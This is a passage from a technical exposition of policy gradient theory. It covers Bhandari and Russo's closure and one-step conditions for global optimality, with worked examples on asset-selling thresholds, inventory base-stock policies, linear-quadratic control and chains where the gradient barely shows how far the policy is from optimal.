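| Log-linear policies | usually not a softmax of the same features | no, in general |
| Neural network policies | usually not a network of the same size | no, in general |

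Threshold policies do not form a convex class. For example, suppose a seller receives offers of 30, 45, 55 or 70. One policy accepts any offer of at least 40, and another accepts any offer of at least 60. Their average rejects 30, accepts 70, and accepts both 45 and 55 with probability 1/2, so it is not a threshold policy. A soft threshold policy, which accepts an offer y with probability 1/(1 + e^{−(θ₀+θ₁y)}), cannot represent this average either. If its acceptance probability is 1/2 at both 45 and 55, it is 1/2 at every offer, including 30 and 70.

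Log-linear policy classes can fail to be convex for a similar reason. Take two states, two actions and a single parameter θ, and let the odds of the first action be e^θ in the first state and e^{2θ} in the second. This is a log-linear policy with one feature, whose value for the first action is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. At θ = 0, the first action has probability 0.5 in both states. At θ = ln 3, its probabilities are 0.75 and 0.90. Averaging the two policies gives probabilities of 0.625 and 0.70, or odds of 5/3 and 7/3. This average is outside the class, because the odds in the second state must be the square of the odds in the first, and (5/3)² is 25/9. Averaging the parameters instead gives the policy at θ = (ln 3)/2, which is in the class but has different probabilities, 0.634 and 0.75.

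The derivative condition in the theorem's third assumption fails here too. At θ = 0, increasing θ raises the two probabilities at rates of 0.25 and 0.5, but the straight line to (0.75, 0.90) requires increases in the ratio 0.25 to 0.4. Changing θ faster or slower scales both rates equally, so it cannot produce that ratio.

Some log-linear classes are convex. For example, if each feature indicates one action in one group of states, the softmax can produce any positive probabilities within each group, and the result is the state-aggregated class. Neural networks rarely have such structure. A softmax network's probabilities depend nonlinearly on its weights, and representing the average of two networks' outputs generally requires a network that contains both.

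### Thresholds and base-stock levels

In Lemmas 3 and 4 of the 2019 paper, Bhandari and Russo also prove that two classical operations problems have no suboptimal stationary points, even though their policy classes are not convex. In both cases they construct the descent direction explicitly.

Lemma 3 considers a seller with one asset. In each round the seller observes the state of the economy, or context, which follows its own Markov chain, and receives an offer whose distribution depends on the context. Accepting the offer ends the process, and rejecting it brings no income in that round. The cost is the negative of the discounted sale price. Under any policy, rejecting an offer in context x is worth c(x), the expected discounted income from later rounds. The policy improvement step therefore accepts exactly the offers above c(x). This is a threshold policy, so the class of soft thresholds,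 together with its limits, is closed under policy improvement.

The soft threshold policy has two parameters, θ₀ and θ₁, for each context. It cannot move along the straight line to the improved policy, but it can increase θ₁ at rate 1 and change θ₀ at rate −c(x). The acceptance probability of an offer y then changes at rate f′ · (y − c(x)), where f′ is the slope of the logistic function and is always positive. The probability rises for every offer above c(x) and falls for every offer below it. Accepting y instead of rejecting it lowers the cost by y − c(x), so the policy gradient theorem gives

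d/dα V = −1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(x, y) · f′ · (y − c(x))²,

where the sum runs over all contexts and offers. The square makes every term nonpositive, and the total is strictly negative because the offers are not all equal to c(x). No finite parameter value is stationary, and the best policy, a sharp threshold, lies at the limit θ₁ → ∞.

Suppose there is one context, offers of 30, 45, 55 and 70 are equally likely, and γ = 0.9. With both parameters at zero, the seller accepts every offer with probability 1/2 and earns about 45.5 on average, so rejecting an offer is worth 0.9 times that, or 40.9. Along the constructed direction, the acceptance probabilities of the four offers change at rates of −2.7, 1.0, 3.5 and 7.3. Along a straight line to the improved policy, they would change at rates of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The proportions are quite different, but every probability moves toward the improved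 policy, and the cost falls at a rate of about 134.

Bhandari and Russo point out that the proof of Theorem 1 assumes more than it needs. In a convex class, a policy can move straight towards any other policy in the class, but the proof requires only some direction that brings the policy closer to π⁺ in every state. This is easy to see with two actions, because Q is linear in the probability of the first action, and any change towards the better action lowers Q.

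Lemma 4 concerns a shop that orders stock over H periods with random demand. The shop pays for each unit it orders and for each unit left over or owed to customers at the end of a period. A base-stock policy has one level θ_t per period and orders max(0, θ_t − s) when the stock is s. The average of two base-stock policies may not be a base-stock policy. For example, the average of the policies with levels 10 and 20 orders 10 units at a stock of 5, which only a level of 15 would do, but it orders 2.5 units at a stock of 15, where a level of 15 would order none.

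Let t be the last period in which the level θ_t differs from the optimal level θ_t⋆. The policy is optimal from period t + 1 on, so its Q-function in period t is the optimal one, which is convex in the order quantity. Moving θ_t towards θ_t⋆ while keeping the other levels fixed changes the order only when the stock is below θ_t. The change is then towards the optimal quantity, so convexity implies that the cost falls. Because the problem has a fixed number of periods and separate parameters for each, the argument only needs the class to contain an optimal policy, not to be closed under policy improvement.

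### How restrictive the assumption is

In *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (November 2019), Wang, Cai and colleagues credited Bhandari and Russo with a global optimality result for general MDPs, but objected that the convex policy class "restricts its applicability to the tabular and LQR settings" (LQR is the linear-quadratic regulator). Their own theorems concern wide two-layer neural networks, whose policies do not form a convex class.

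The remark is a fair description of Theorem 1. Of the four main examples in the 2019 paper, tabular softmax policies and linear-quadratic control satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, while threshold and base-stock policies need separate proofs. But the assumption that the policy class is closed under policy improvement narrows the theorem about as much as convexity does. State-aggregated policies form convex classes of any size, and they usually fall outside the theorem because they are not closed under improvement. Sherman and colleagues think a closure condition is unlikely to hold in an MDP without special structure unless the class contains nearly every policy. If they are right, dropping convexity while keeping closure would extend the theorem mainly to problems with known structure, such as the seller's.

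For some of those problems, enlarging the class also restores convexity. In the seller's problem, the larger class can consist of every policy whose probability of acceptance never decreases as the offer rises. This class is convex because averages of such policies have the same property, and it is closed under improvement because it contains every threshold policy. The theorem then applies directly if the parameters are the acceptance probabilities themselves. With the 10 contexts and 50 possible offers in Bhandari and Russo's experiment, this would require 500 parameters, whereas the soft thresholds need only 20.

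Enlarging a policy class can also invalidate a guarantee of global optimality. *A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* (2021) gives a linear-quadratic problem in which extending the class from linear to piecewise linear policies creates local minima, even though the larger class still contains the optimal linear policy. The assumptions of Theorem 1 must hold at every policy in the class, but the cost-to-go under a nonlinear policy is generally not quadratic. The improved policy may then lie outside the class, and Q may not be convex in the action. The tractability of linear-quadratic control therefore depends on the choice of linear policies as well as on the dynamics and costs.

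The remark by Wang and colleagues is too narrow as a description of the whole 2019 paper, because Lemmas 3 and 4 establish global optimality for two policy classes that are not convex. Those proofs are not a general method, because each relies on knowing what the improved or optimal policy looks like and on a parameterisation that can move every relevant action towards it. That knowledge is not available for a log-linear or neural policy in an arbitrary MDP. In 2020 Bhandari and Russo replaced class convexity with a weaker condition on the stationary points of the one-step problem.

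Sherman and colleagues (2025) drop closure and assume gradient dominance within the policy class, but they still require the class to be convex. Their method, policy mirror descent, minimizes the one-step objective plus a penalty for moving far from the current policy. The first-order measure in their gradient dominance condition allows straight moves towards any other policy in the class. In a non-convex class, such a move may be impossible, so a method could get stuck at a policy where the measure is still large. They call their assumptions and the closure conditions strictly incomparable, because closure can hold for a class that is not convex. The seller's threshold policies are an example of such a class.

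## Replacing class convexity with conditions on the one-step problem

The final version of the theorem, which Bhandari and Russo published in *Operations Research* in 2024, replaces the requirement that the policy class be convex with the requirement that gradient descent can minimize the one-step objective. Threshold policies meet this new requirement, so the theorem now covers them without a separate proof.

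### The conditions

Let B_θ(θ′) be the one-step objective when the current policy has parameter θ and the candidate has parameter θ′. The allowed parameters form a convex set.

- Condition 0 (differentiability): near θ′ = θ, both B_θ(θ′) and Σ_s d_θ′(s) V_θ(s) are continuously differentiable functions of θ′.
- Condition 1 (closure): for every policy π in the class, the class also contains a policy π⁺ with T_π⁺ V_π = T V_π.
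- Condition 2.A: for every current policy in the class, each stationary point of the one-step objective minimizes it over the class.
- Condition 2.B: for every current policy in the class, the one-step objective is gradient dominated. That is, constants c > 0 and μ ≥ 0 exist such that

B_θ(θ′) − min B_θ ≤ max_v [ c⟨∇B_θ(θ′), θ′ − v⟩ − (μ/2)‖θ′ − v‖² ],

where v ranges over all allowed parameters. With μ = 0 this is gradient dominance of degree one, and with μ > 0 it is degree two.

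Condition 1 is the closure assumption of 2019. Condition 0 is weaker than the 2019 regularity assumption because it concerns averages over states, whereas the 2019 theorem needed the action π_θ(s) to have a derivative in θ in every state. For example, suppose a seller accepts an offer y exactly when y ≥ θ. For a fixed offer, the decision jumps at θ = y and is constant everywhere else, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. But if offers come from a continuous distribution, the average result changes smoothly with θ.

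Condition 0 also gives a short proof of the policy gradient theorem that works for deterministic policies. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which compares two policies π and π′ by the cost of using π′ one step at a time:

V(π′) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π′(s) [ (T_π′ V_π)(s) − V_π(s) ].

It follows from a recursion. The difference V_π′(s) − V_π(s) equals the one-step difference (T_π′ V_π)(s) − V_π(s) plus γ times the expected value of V_π′ − V_π at the next state under π′. Substituting this formula into itself repeatedly gives the expected discounted sum of the one-step differences along the path of π′.

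Let π = π_θ and π′ = π_θ′, and define L(x, y) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_x(s) Q_θ(s, π_y(s)), where x determines the distribution of visited states and y determines the actions. The lemma becomes V(θ′) − V(θ) = L(θ′, θ′) − L(θ′, θ). When we differentiate with respect to θ′ at θ′ = θ, the derivative through the visited states appears in both terms and cancels. This leaves the derivative through the actions, which is 1/(1 − γ) times the gradient of the one-step objective.

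### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 states that under Conditions 0, 1 and 2.A, a parameter θ is a stationary point of V if and only if π_θ is globally optimal. The initial distribution ρ must cover every state that an optimal policy visits, whereas the 2019 version required it to cover every state.

If π_θ is optimal, then θ is a stationary point of V, because no small change to θ can lower the cost. Conversely, suppose θ is a stationary point of V, and write π for π_θ. The gradients of V and of the one-step objective B_π at θ differ only by the positive factor 1/(1 − γ). No feasible small change lowers V to first order, so none lowers B_π to first order either, and θ is also a stationary point of B_π.

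Condition 2.A now implies that π minimizes B_π over the whole class. Using π for one step and π afterwards is the same as using π throughout, so B_π(π) is the average of V_π over the visited states, and

Σ_s d_π(s) V_π(s) = min over π′ in the class of Σ_s d_π(s) (T_π′ V_π)(s).

Closure gives the value of the right-hand side. No policy at all can achieve less than (T V_π)(s) in any state, and by Condition 1 the class contains a policy that achieves exactly this in every state. Therefore

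Σ_s d_π(s) [ V_π(s) − (T V_π)(s) ] = 0.

The bracket is the Bellman error, which is never negative, so it must be zero wherever d_π is positive. Since d_π(s) ≥ (1 − γ)ρ(s), this includes every state that ρ covers, and hence every state that the optimal policy π⋆ visits.

The last step uses the performance difference lemma to compare π with π⋆:

V(π) − V(π⋆) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π⋆(s) [ V_π(s) − (T_π⋆ V_π)(s) ] ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π⋆(s) [ V_π(s) − (T V_π)(s) ] = 0.

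The inequality holds because T minimizes over actions, so T V_π ≤ T_π⋆ V_π. The cost of π is therefore no higher than that of π⋆, so π is optimal.

In the two-state problem, the proof breaks down at the closure step. "Always left" has a one-step objective of 5.08, the lowest in its class, but "stay put", which lies outside the class, achieves 4.984. "Always left" is therefore a stationary point with an average Bellman error of 0.096 rather than zero.

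Theorem 1 describes only stationary points, so Bhandari and Russo use a standard result on projected gradient descent to cover the algorithm's iterates. Suppose V is smooth and the set of parameters with cost below any given level is bounded. Then, with a small enough constant step size, the cost never increases, and the iterates have limit points, all of them stationary. If Theorem 1 also applies, the cost converges to the global optimum. Tabular softmax policies do not meet the boundedness condition, because their parameters must go to infinity to approach an optimal policy.

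### Why the new condition is weaker

Condition 2.A replaces the 2019 theorem's assumptions that the policy class and the Q-functions are convex. Those assumptions imply Condition 2.A, which can be shown by applying the tangent argument from the 2019 proof to any candidate policy and any better policy in the class.

The converse is false. Condition 2.A requires only that some small change in the parameters lowers the one-step cost, however that change moves the policy. The seller's soft thresholds therefore satisfy it, although they cannot move straight towards the improved policy.

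Condition 2.A also excludes bad parameterisations of good classes, such as the workshop owner's 1/2 + 4θ³, because the one-step objective has zero gradient at θ = 0 but is not minimised there.

The one-step objective is easier to analyse than V because the visited states and the Q-function stay fixed while the candidate policy varies. It can still be hard to minimize over a complicated policy class. For a neural network, Condition 2.A concerns the network's training loss, and Bhandari and Russo refer to the literature on such losses rather than proving that the condition holds.

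Theorem 1 needs only a weaker assumption than Condition 2.A. Its proof considers the one-step objective only at the current policy's own parameter, so it would be enough that no policy in the class is a suboptimal stationary point of its own one-step objective. Bhandari and Russo's stronger condition has the advantage that it can be checked for a general visiting distribution and a general Q-function.

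### Theorem 2 and its constant

Theorem 2 replaces Condition 2.A by Condition 2.B and concludes that V itself is gradient dominated. The proof needs a number κ, the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well ρ covers the important states. It is the smallest number such that, for every policy π in the class,

Σ_s ρ(s) [ V_π(s) − V⋆(s) ] ≤ κ/(1 − γ) · Σ_s ρ(s) [ V_π(s) − (T V_π)(s) ].

The left-hand side is the gap V(π) − V(π⋆). The proof then bounds the right-hand side in two steps. Since ρ(s) ≤ d_π(s)/(1 − γ), replacing ρ by d_π costs at most another factor of 1/(1 − γ). By closure, the average Bellman error under d_π equals the amount by which the best policy in the class improves on π in the one-step problem. Together,

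V(π) − V(π⋆) ≤ κ/(1 − γ)² · [ B_π(π) − min B_π ].

Condition 2.B bounds the last bracket in terms of ∇B_π, which equals (1 − γ)∇V. The result is

V(θ) − V(π⋆) ≤ κ/(1 − γ) · max_v [ c⟨∇V(θ), θ − v⟩ − μ/(2(1 − γ)) · ‖θ − v‖² ].

For degree one (μ = 0), the gap is at most cκ/(1 − γ) times the largest first-order improvement. For degree two with unconstrained parameters, maximizing over v gives

V(θ) − V(π⋆) ≤ κc²/(2μ) · ‖∇V(θ)‖²,

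which is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ/(κc²).

The preprint of Bhandari and Russo's revised paper states the theorem with the factor (1 − γ)/κ, but its proof yields the inverse, κ/(1 − γ). *Global Optimality of PG methods*, the online appendix to the journal article, gives the correct factor.

The workshop example shows that the preprint's factor is wrong. At "never maintain", the gap to the optimum is 19 − 11 = 8. The slopes of V are −0.4 and −7.6, and each probability can rise by 1, so the largest first-order improvement is also 8. The one-step objective is linear, so c = 1. The Bellman error is 0.8 in both states, so the definition of κ requires 8 ≤ 10κ × 0.8, which gives κ ≥ 1. The preprint's factor is then at most 0.1, so its bound on the gap is at most 0.8, below the actual gap of 8. The correct factor is at least 10, which gives a bound of at least 80.

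### Tabular and linear-quadratic problems

If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the class contains every policy and is therefore closed. The one-step objective is linear in these probabilities, so Condition 2.B holds with c = 1 and μ = 0. Both theorems apply, and V is gradient dominated of degree one.

For costs between −1 and 1 and γ of at least 1/3, Bhandari and Russo turn this into a rate for projected gradient descent. After T steps, the gap in average cost per step is at most

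√( 8γ|S||A|κ²Δ / ((1 − γ)⁴T) ),

where Δ is the initial gap. In terms of the total cost, this is the rate that Agarwal and colleagues obtained, with κ in the place of their coverage ratio.

Adding a small penalty to the per-step cost gives a faster rate. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the policy's action probabilities, which grows without bound as any probability approaches zero. The one-step objective is then strongly convex, so V is gradient dominated of degree two, and suitable first-order methods converge at a geometric rate.

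The penalty leads to a slightly worse policy. Bhandari and Russo show that the per-step cost of the penalised problem's optimal policy exceeds the true optimum by at most λ(1 + log(1 + C/λ)), where C is twice the largest cost divided by 1 − γ. In the workshop, where C is 60, setting λ = 0.01 adds at most 0.097 per day, or 0.97 in a total cost of 11.

Linear-quadratic control satisfies the conditions because of the form of its Q-function. Let the next state be Fx + Gu and the cost xᵀCx + uᵀRu, where C and R are now positive definite matrices. A stable linear policy has a quadratic value function xᵀPx, so

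Q_π(x, u) = xᵀCx + uᵀRu + γ(Fx + Gu)ᵀP(Fx + Gu).

In state x, the one-step cost is a convex quadratic function of the action u, with its minimum at u = −γ(R + γGᵀPG)⁻¹GᵀPF x. The improved policy is again linear, so the class of linear policies is closed under policy improvement. The one-step objective is also a strongly convex quadratic function of the candidate policy's matrix. Its strong convexity constant μ is at least 2(1 − γ) times the smallest eigenvalue of R times the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the initial state. This bound is positive because the initial state varies in every direction. V therefore satisfies gradient dominance of degree two, which Fazel and colleagues had proved by manipulating the closed formulas.

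The costs in this problem are unbounded, which the general theorems do not allow. Bhandari and Russo therefore check that the Bellman operators keep the necessary properties for stable linear policies and quadratic value functions, and they prove separately that every stationary point is optimal.

The bound can be close to the actual optimality gap. In the one-dimensional problem with next state x + u, cost x² + u² and γ = 1/2, the policy u = −x has cost 2 and the optimal policy has cost √2, a gap of 0.586. At u = −x, the slope of V with respect to the policy's coefficient is 2, the one-step objective has c = 1 and μ = 2, and κ is about 0.604, so the bound κc²‖∇V‖²/(2μ) is about 0.604.

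### Selling an asset with a threshold

The revised conditions allow sharp thresholds in the seller's problem. Suppose there is one context, offers are uniform on [1, 2], and γ = 0.9. The seller accepts any offer of at least θ, where θ is between 1 and 2.

Let W(θ) be the expected discounted sale price before the seller sees an offer, so the cost is V = −W. The seller accepts an offer with probability 2 − θ. These acceptances contribute the integral of y from θ to 2, which is 2 − θ²/2. With probability θ − 1 the seller rejects the offer and is in the same position one round later, which is worth 0.9W. So W = 2 − θ²/2 + 0.9(θ − 1)W, and

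W(θ) = (2 − θ²/2)/(1.9 − 0.9θ).

The slope has a simple form. Changing θ slightly only changes the decision on offers close to θ. Rejecting such an offer instead of accepting it gives up θ and gains 0.9W(θ). Hence

W′(θ) = (0.9W(θ) − θ)/(1.9 − 0.9θ).

| Threshold θ | Expected price W | Value of rejecting, 0.9W | Slope of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.350 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 1.561 | 1.405 | 0.25 |
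| 1.435 | 1.595 | 1.435 | 0.00 |
| 1.6 | 1.565 | 1.409 | −0.42 |
| 1.8 | 1.357 | 1.221 | −2.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.45θ² − 1.9θ + 1.8 = 0. The roots are about 1.435 and 2.787, and only the first is an allowed threshold, so it is the only stationary point. It is optimal because the seller then accepts exactly the offers worth more than waiting. Starting from θ = 1, gradient ascent on W with a step size of 0.5 gives 1.175, 1.308, 1.389, 1.423, 1.433 and 1.435.

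Like other threshold classes, this one is not convex, but the revised conditions hold:

- Condition 0 holds because the offers have a continuous density, although the decision on any single offer jumps.
- Condition 1 holds because, whatever the current threshold, the improvement step accepts exactly the offers above 0.9W(θ). Starting from θ = 1, repeated improvement gives the thresholds 1.35, 1.430 and 1.435.
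- Condition 2.A holds because the one-step reward of a candidate threshold θ′ has a slope proportional to 0.9W(θ) − θ′. It rises up to θ′ = 0.9W(θ) and falls after that.

If rejecting is worth less than the lowest offer, the one-step reward decreases as the threshold rises from its lowest value, so that value is the stationary point. For example, when γ = 0.6, a seller who accepts every offer earns 1.5, so rejecting is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, less than the lowest offer of 1. The threshold θ = 1 is then stationary and optimal.

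With uniform offers, the guarantee also follows more simply from convexity. Writing D for 1.9 − 0.9θ, W equals 2.346 − 0.617D − 0.228/D, which is concave in θ, so the cost is convex in θ. This convexity is a coincidence of the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that the density of offers rises linearly from 0.1 at an offer of 1 to 1.9 at an offer of 2. The slope of W is then 0.05 at θ = 1, rises to about 0.16 near θ = 1.3 and falls to zero at θ ≈ 1.541, so the cost is not convex in θ. The theorem still applies, and 1.541 is the only stationary point.

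Lemma 9 of the Bhandari and Russo preprint shows that the problem also satisfies Condition 2.B, with μ = 0 and c = β, where

β = (largest density of any offer)/(smallest density of any offer),

taken over all contexts and all offers. For uniform offers β = 1, and for the rising density β = 19.

The constant β is the ratio of two bounds, one on the one-step loss and one on the first-order gain from moving to the best one-step threshold. Suppose the candidate threshold is θ and the best one-step threshold is m. The loss comes from wrong decisions on offers between θ and m. Each loses at most |m − θ|, so the total loss is at most the largest density times (m − θ)². The slope at θ is the density at θ times m − θ, so moving the threshold to m gives a first-order gain of at least the smallest density times (m − θ)². A small density at θ makes the gradient small even when many offers lie between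 θ and m, so a method can be slow to leave a region where offers are rare.

For this problem, Theorem 2 bounds the optimality gap by β/(1 − γ) times the largest first-order improvement, since κ is at most 1. At θ = 1 with uniform offers, the true gap is 0.095 and the bound is 10 × 0.35 = 3.5. The bound is loose here, but it holds for any number of contexts and any smooth, positive density.

With several contexts, closure requires a separate threshold for each, because the value of rejecting an offer depends on the context and so the improved policy's threshold generally does too. A seller who must use the same threshold in good and bad markets is restricted like the controller in the two-state problem, and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

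### How often closure holds

Closure is the strongest of the remaining conditions because it concerns every policy in the class, including bad ones. In an early draft of their paper, Bhandari and Russo argued that closure is still much weaker than requiring the class to contain nearly all policies. In their view, it holds when the designer knows enough about the problem to choose a class that suits the objective, as with linear policies in linear-quadratic control and threshold policies in optimal stopping.

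The reply is convincing for problems whose structure is known. Bhandari and Russo also give a more general way to obtain a closed policy class, using knowledge of the Q-functions. If a family of functions contains the Q-function of every policy, the policies that are greedy with respect to some member of the family form a closed class, because every improvement step is greedy with respect to a Q-function.

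The main example is the linear MDP, where costs and transition probabilities are linear in given features of the state and action. The Q-function of every policy is then linear in the same features, so a class with one parameter per feature is closed, regardless of the number of states. To make the policies smooth, Bhandari and Russo let π_θ(s) be the action probabilities that minimize the average linear score plus the penalty λ from the tabular case. Such policies generally do not form a convex class.

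Condition 2.A nevertheless holds. Suppose θ moves straight towards w, the parameter of the improved policy. In each state, let δ be the vector of differences between the scores under w and under θ, measured relative to one fixed action. The one-step cost in that state changes at the rate −δᵀH⁻¹δ/λ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalty (before multiplying by λ). Since H is positive definite, the one-step cost falls in every state where the two policies differ and rises in none, even though the action probabilities do not move in a straight line.

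Outside such cases, the condition is demanding, as Sherman and colleagues warned. It may fail even if an optimal policy is known to have a simple form, because improving a suboptimal policy can produce a policy without a simple form.

Base-stock policies show this. Suppose a shop faces a demand of exactly 10 units in each of two periods. A unit costs 1 to order, 3 to keep until the end of a period and 5 if a customer has to wait for it. In the second period, the current policy orders up to a level of only 5, which is too low. The best first-period order, given this second period, depends on the stock as follows:

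| Stock in the first period | Total cost of ordering nothing | Total cost of ordering up to 20 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 34 | 38 | order nothing |
| 15 | 40 | 35 | order 5 units |

With 15 units in stock, buying enough for both periods to avoid the shortage is worthwhile. With 12 units, the purchase needed is too large to be worthwhile. A base-stock policy never orders more when there is more stock, so the improved policy is not in the class of base-stock policies, although a base-stock policy is optimal for the whole problem. Bhandari and Russo therefore do not apply Theorem 1 to inventory control, and instead treat it with a separate argument for finite horizons.

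For nearly closed classes, Bhandari and Russo prove a weaker guarantee, in which the loss at a stationary point is proportional to the error of the best improvement step the class allows.

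## States that the policy rarely visits

The policy gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so it carries little information about states that the policy rarely reaches. To address this, Bhandari and Russo assume that the initial distribution ρ gives positive probability to every state that an optimal policy visits.

### Where the proofs use the assumption

In the proof of Theorem 1, a stationary point has zero Bellman error in the states that the current policy π visits, but the gap to the optimum depends on the error in the states that π⋆ visits. The assumption connects the two through d_π(s) ≥ (1 − γ)ρ(s), which holds for every policy because the first state does not depend on the policy. Without the assumption, π⋆ could pass through states that π never enters, and the gradient would not reflect π's bad choices there.

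Bhandari and Russo point out that many of their proofs need only a consequence of the assumption, namely that every policy visits every state that an optimal policy visits. Sufficiently random dynamics can ensure this without relying on ρ.

### The concentrability coefficient

The constant in Theorem 2 also depends on how well ρ covers the important states. The coefficient κ measures this: the gap to the optimum is at most κ/(1 − γ) times the Bellman error averaged over ρ. If κ is large, a policy can be far from optimal although one step of improvement gains little in the states drawn from ρ. Theorem 4 in the paper gives three upper bounds:

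- If there are finitely many states, κ ≤ 1/min_s ρ(s).
- For any optimal policy π⋆, κ ≤ max_s d_π⋆(s)/ρ(s).
- If the Bellman optimality operator T shrinks distances by the factor γ in some norm, and the ρ-weighted average of |J| always lies between c‖J‖ and C‖J‖, then κ ≤ C/c.

By the performance difference lemma, the gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the Bellman error averaged over d_π⋆. That average is at most the average over ρ times the largest ratio of d_π⋆ to ρ, which gives the second bound. The first bound follows because no occupancy exceeds 1.

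For the third, the triangle inequality gives ‖V_π − V⋆‖ ≤ ‖V_π − T V_π‖ + ‖T V_π − T V⋆‖. The last term is at most γ‖V_π − V⋆‖, so ‖V_π − V⋆‖ ≤ ‖V_π − T V_π‖/(1 − γ). Changing from this norm to the ρ-weighted average and back introduces the factor C/c.

In the workshop, "always maintain" spends 95% of its discounted time with a good machine, and ρ gives that state probability 1/2, so the second bound is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The first bound is 2. The second is exact here because κ must be at least 1.9 for the policy that maintains only a worn machine. That policy costs 15, which is 4 above the optimum. Its Bellman error is 0.421 for a good machine and zero for a worn one, an average of 0.2105 under ρ, and 4 ≤ 10κ × 0.2105 requires κ ≥ 1.9.

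Older analyses of approximate dynamic programming used a stricter concentrability coefficient. Agarwal and colleagues explain that requiring this coefficient to be finite restricts the dynamics of the MDP, while the ratio in the second bound involves only one optimal policy and does not restrict them.

The constants can be much smaller in problems with special structure. In the asset-selling problem, let ρ be the long-run distribution of contexts and offers in a market where the seller never sells. Lemma 11 shows that κ is then at most 1. Rejecting an offer leaves this distribution unchanged and accepting one ends the process, so T shrinks ρ-weighted average distances by a factor of γ, and C = c = 1. A seller with a market simulator can draw initial states from ρ by running it without selling.

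In linear-quadratic control, Lemma 12 gives

κ ≤ (1 − γ)/(1 − γ‖F − GK⋆‖²) · λ_max/λ_min,

where F − GK⋆ is the matrix that moves the state under the optimal policy, and λ_max and λ_min are the extreme eigenvalues of the initial state's second-moment matrix. The value functions are quadratic, so ρ only has to vary in every direction and need not resemble the states that the optimal policy visits. In the earlier one-dimensional problem with next state x + u, the optimal policy moves the initial state from ±1 to ±0.586, which has probability zero under ρ, so the largest ratio is infinite. Lemma 12 still gives κ ≤ 0.604.

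The formula makes sense only if ‖F − GK⋆‖ is below 1/√γ. Bhandari and Russo treat this as a consequence of stability, but stability bounds the matrix's eigenvalues, not its norm. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) brings every state to zero in two steps, yet its norm is 10. If F is such a matrix and the penalty on control is large, the optimal policy can leave it almost unchanged.

### A chain with a distant saving

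This chain is modelled on one that Agarwal and colleagues use. The states are numbered 0 to 10, and every run starts in state 0. In each state, one of four actions moves the process one state forward, and the other three move it one state back, or leave it in state 0 if it is already there. Every action costs 0 except the forward action in state 10, which keeps the process there and costs −1. With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy always goes forward and has a total discounted cost of −0.99¹⁰/0.01 = −90.4.

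The parameters are the forward probabilities, one for each state. The coverage assumption is the only one that fails, since the class is convex and closed under policy improvement and the one-step objective is linear.

Suppose the policy chooses uniformly among the four actions, so every forward probability is 1/4. Its total cost is −0.00024. By the policy gradient theorem, the derivative of V with respect to a state's forward probability is 100 times that state's occupancy times the difference between the Q-values of going forward and going back.

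| State | Occupancy | Q-value of forward minus back | Slope of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.0000094 | −0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | −0.0049 | −0.0012 |
| 9 | 0.000029 | −0.43 | −0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.0000094 | −1.33 | −0.0013 |

The policy goes back three times as often as it goes forward, so the occupancy falls by a factor of about 3 with each state further from the start. The Q-value difference falls by about the same factor with each state further from the end, because one forward step helps only if the policy then happens to cover the remaining distance. The product of the two is therefore tiny in every state. To first order, the estimated saving from raising all eleven probabilities to 1 is 0.0096, but the actual saving is 90.4.

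Each additional state divides the slopes by about 3.06:

| Last state | Typical slope | Gap to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0012 | 90.4 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 81.8 |
| 40 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 66.9 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove a more general result for a chain of H + 2 states with γ = H/(H + 1). If every forward probability is below 1/4, the gradient is at most (1/3)^{H/4}, while the gap is at least about (H + 1)/8. The same bound holds for higher derivatives, up to an order that grows like H/log H, so methods that use curvature to escape saddle points do not help either. The constants are loose, and the gradient bound applies only to chains of more than 500 states, but the table shows the same effect with 11 states.

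The small gradient is consistent with Theorem 2 because κ is infinite here. The policy that always goes back has a cost of zero and no Bellman error in state 0, so no finite κ can account for its gap of 90.4. This policy is also a stationary point, with every slope exactly zero.

Bhandari and Russo describe a chain in which the gradient keeps the policy from improving. Each step costs 1 in the first state, 2 in the states between and 0 in the last. With five states and γ = 0.99, "always left" costs 100 from the first state and "always right" costs 6.88. At "always left", the slope in the first state's probability of going right is +99, because a single step to the right only replaces a cost of 1 with a cost of 2. The slopes in the other states are zero. "Always left" is therefore a local minimum, even though each state has its own parameter, unlike in the two-state problem.

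Starting the first chain in each of its 11 states with equal probability avoids this problem. The second bound then gives κ ≤ 10.5, and under the uniform policy the slope in state 10 has magnitude at least 0.12, about a hundred times larger than before. Descent can learn the right action in states near the end first and then work backwards.

Agarwal and colleagues train a policy from one initial state distribution, μ, and evaluate it from another, ρ. Their bound on the optimality gap under ρ contains the largest ratio, over all states, of d_π⋆ to μ, where d_π⋆ is the state occupancy of an optimal policy started from ρ. This maximum is smallest, at 1, when μ equals d_π⋆, so it helps to start training runs in states that a good policy would visit.

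### REINFORCE from a fixed start state

These remedies require a simulator that can start in any state, which Bhandari and Russo assume is available. An experimenter cannot choose ρ this way when a robot begins every attempt in the same position or a business has only its current customers.

REINFORCE has a worse problem than a small gradient, because most of its gradient estimates can be exactly zero. In the chain that ends at state 10, the uniform policy takes 177,124 steps on average to first reach the last state. In the chain that ends at state 20, it takes more than 10 billion. With runs of 500 steps, fewer than one run in 300 reaches state 10. The remaining runs have no costs, so their gradient estimates are zero. From these estimates alone, a learner cannot distinguish this policy from an optimal one.

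Adding random actions does not solve the problem, because the uniform policy is already as random as possible. Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* that the coverage ratio can still be exponential in the number of states when the policy acts at random with some probability. Other algorithms do solve such chains, so the difficulty lies in searching for a policy with a small gradient. Agarwal and colleagues mention E³ and R-MAX, which seek out unfamiliar states and need a number of samples polynomial in the size of the problem.

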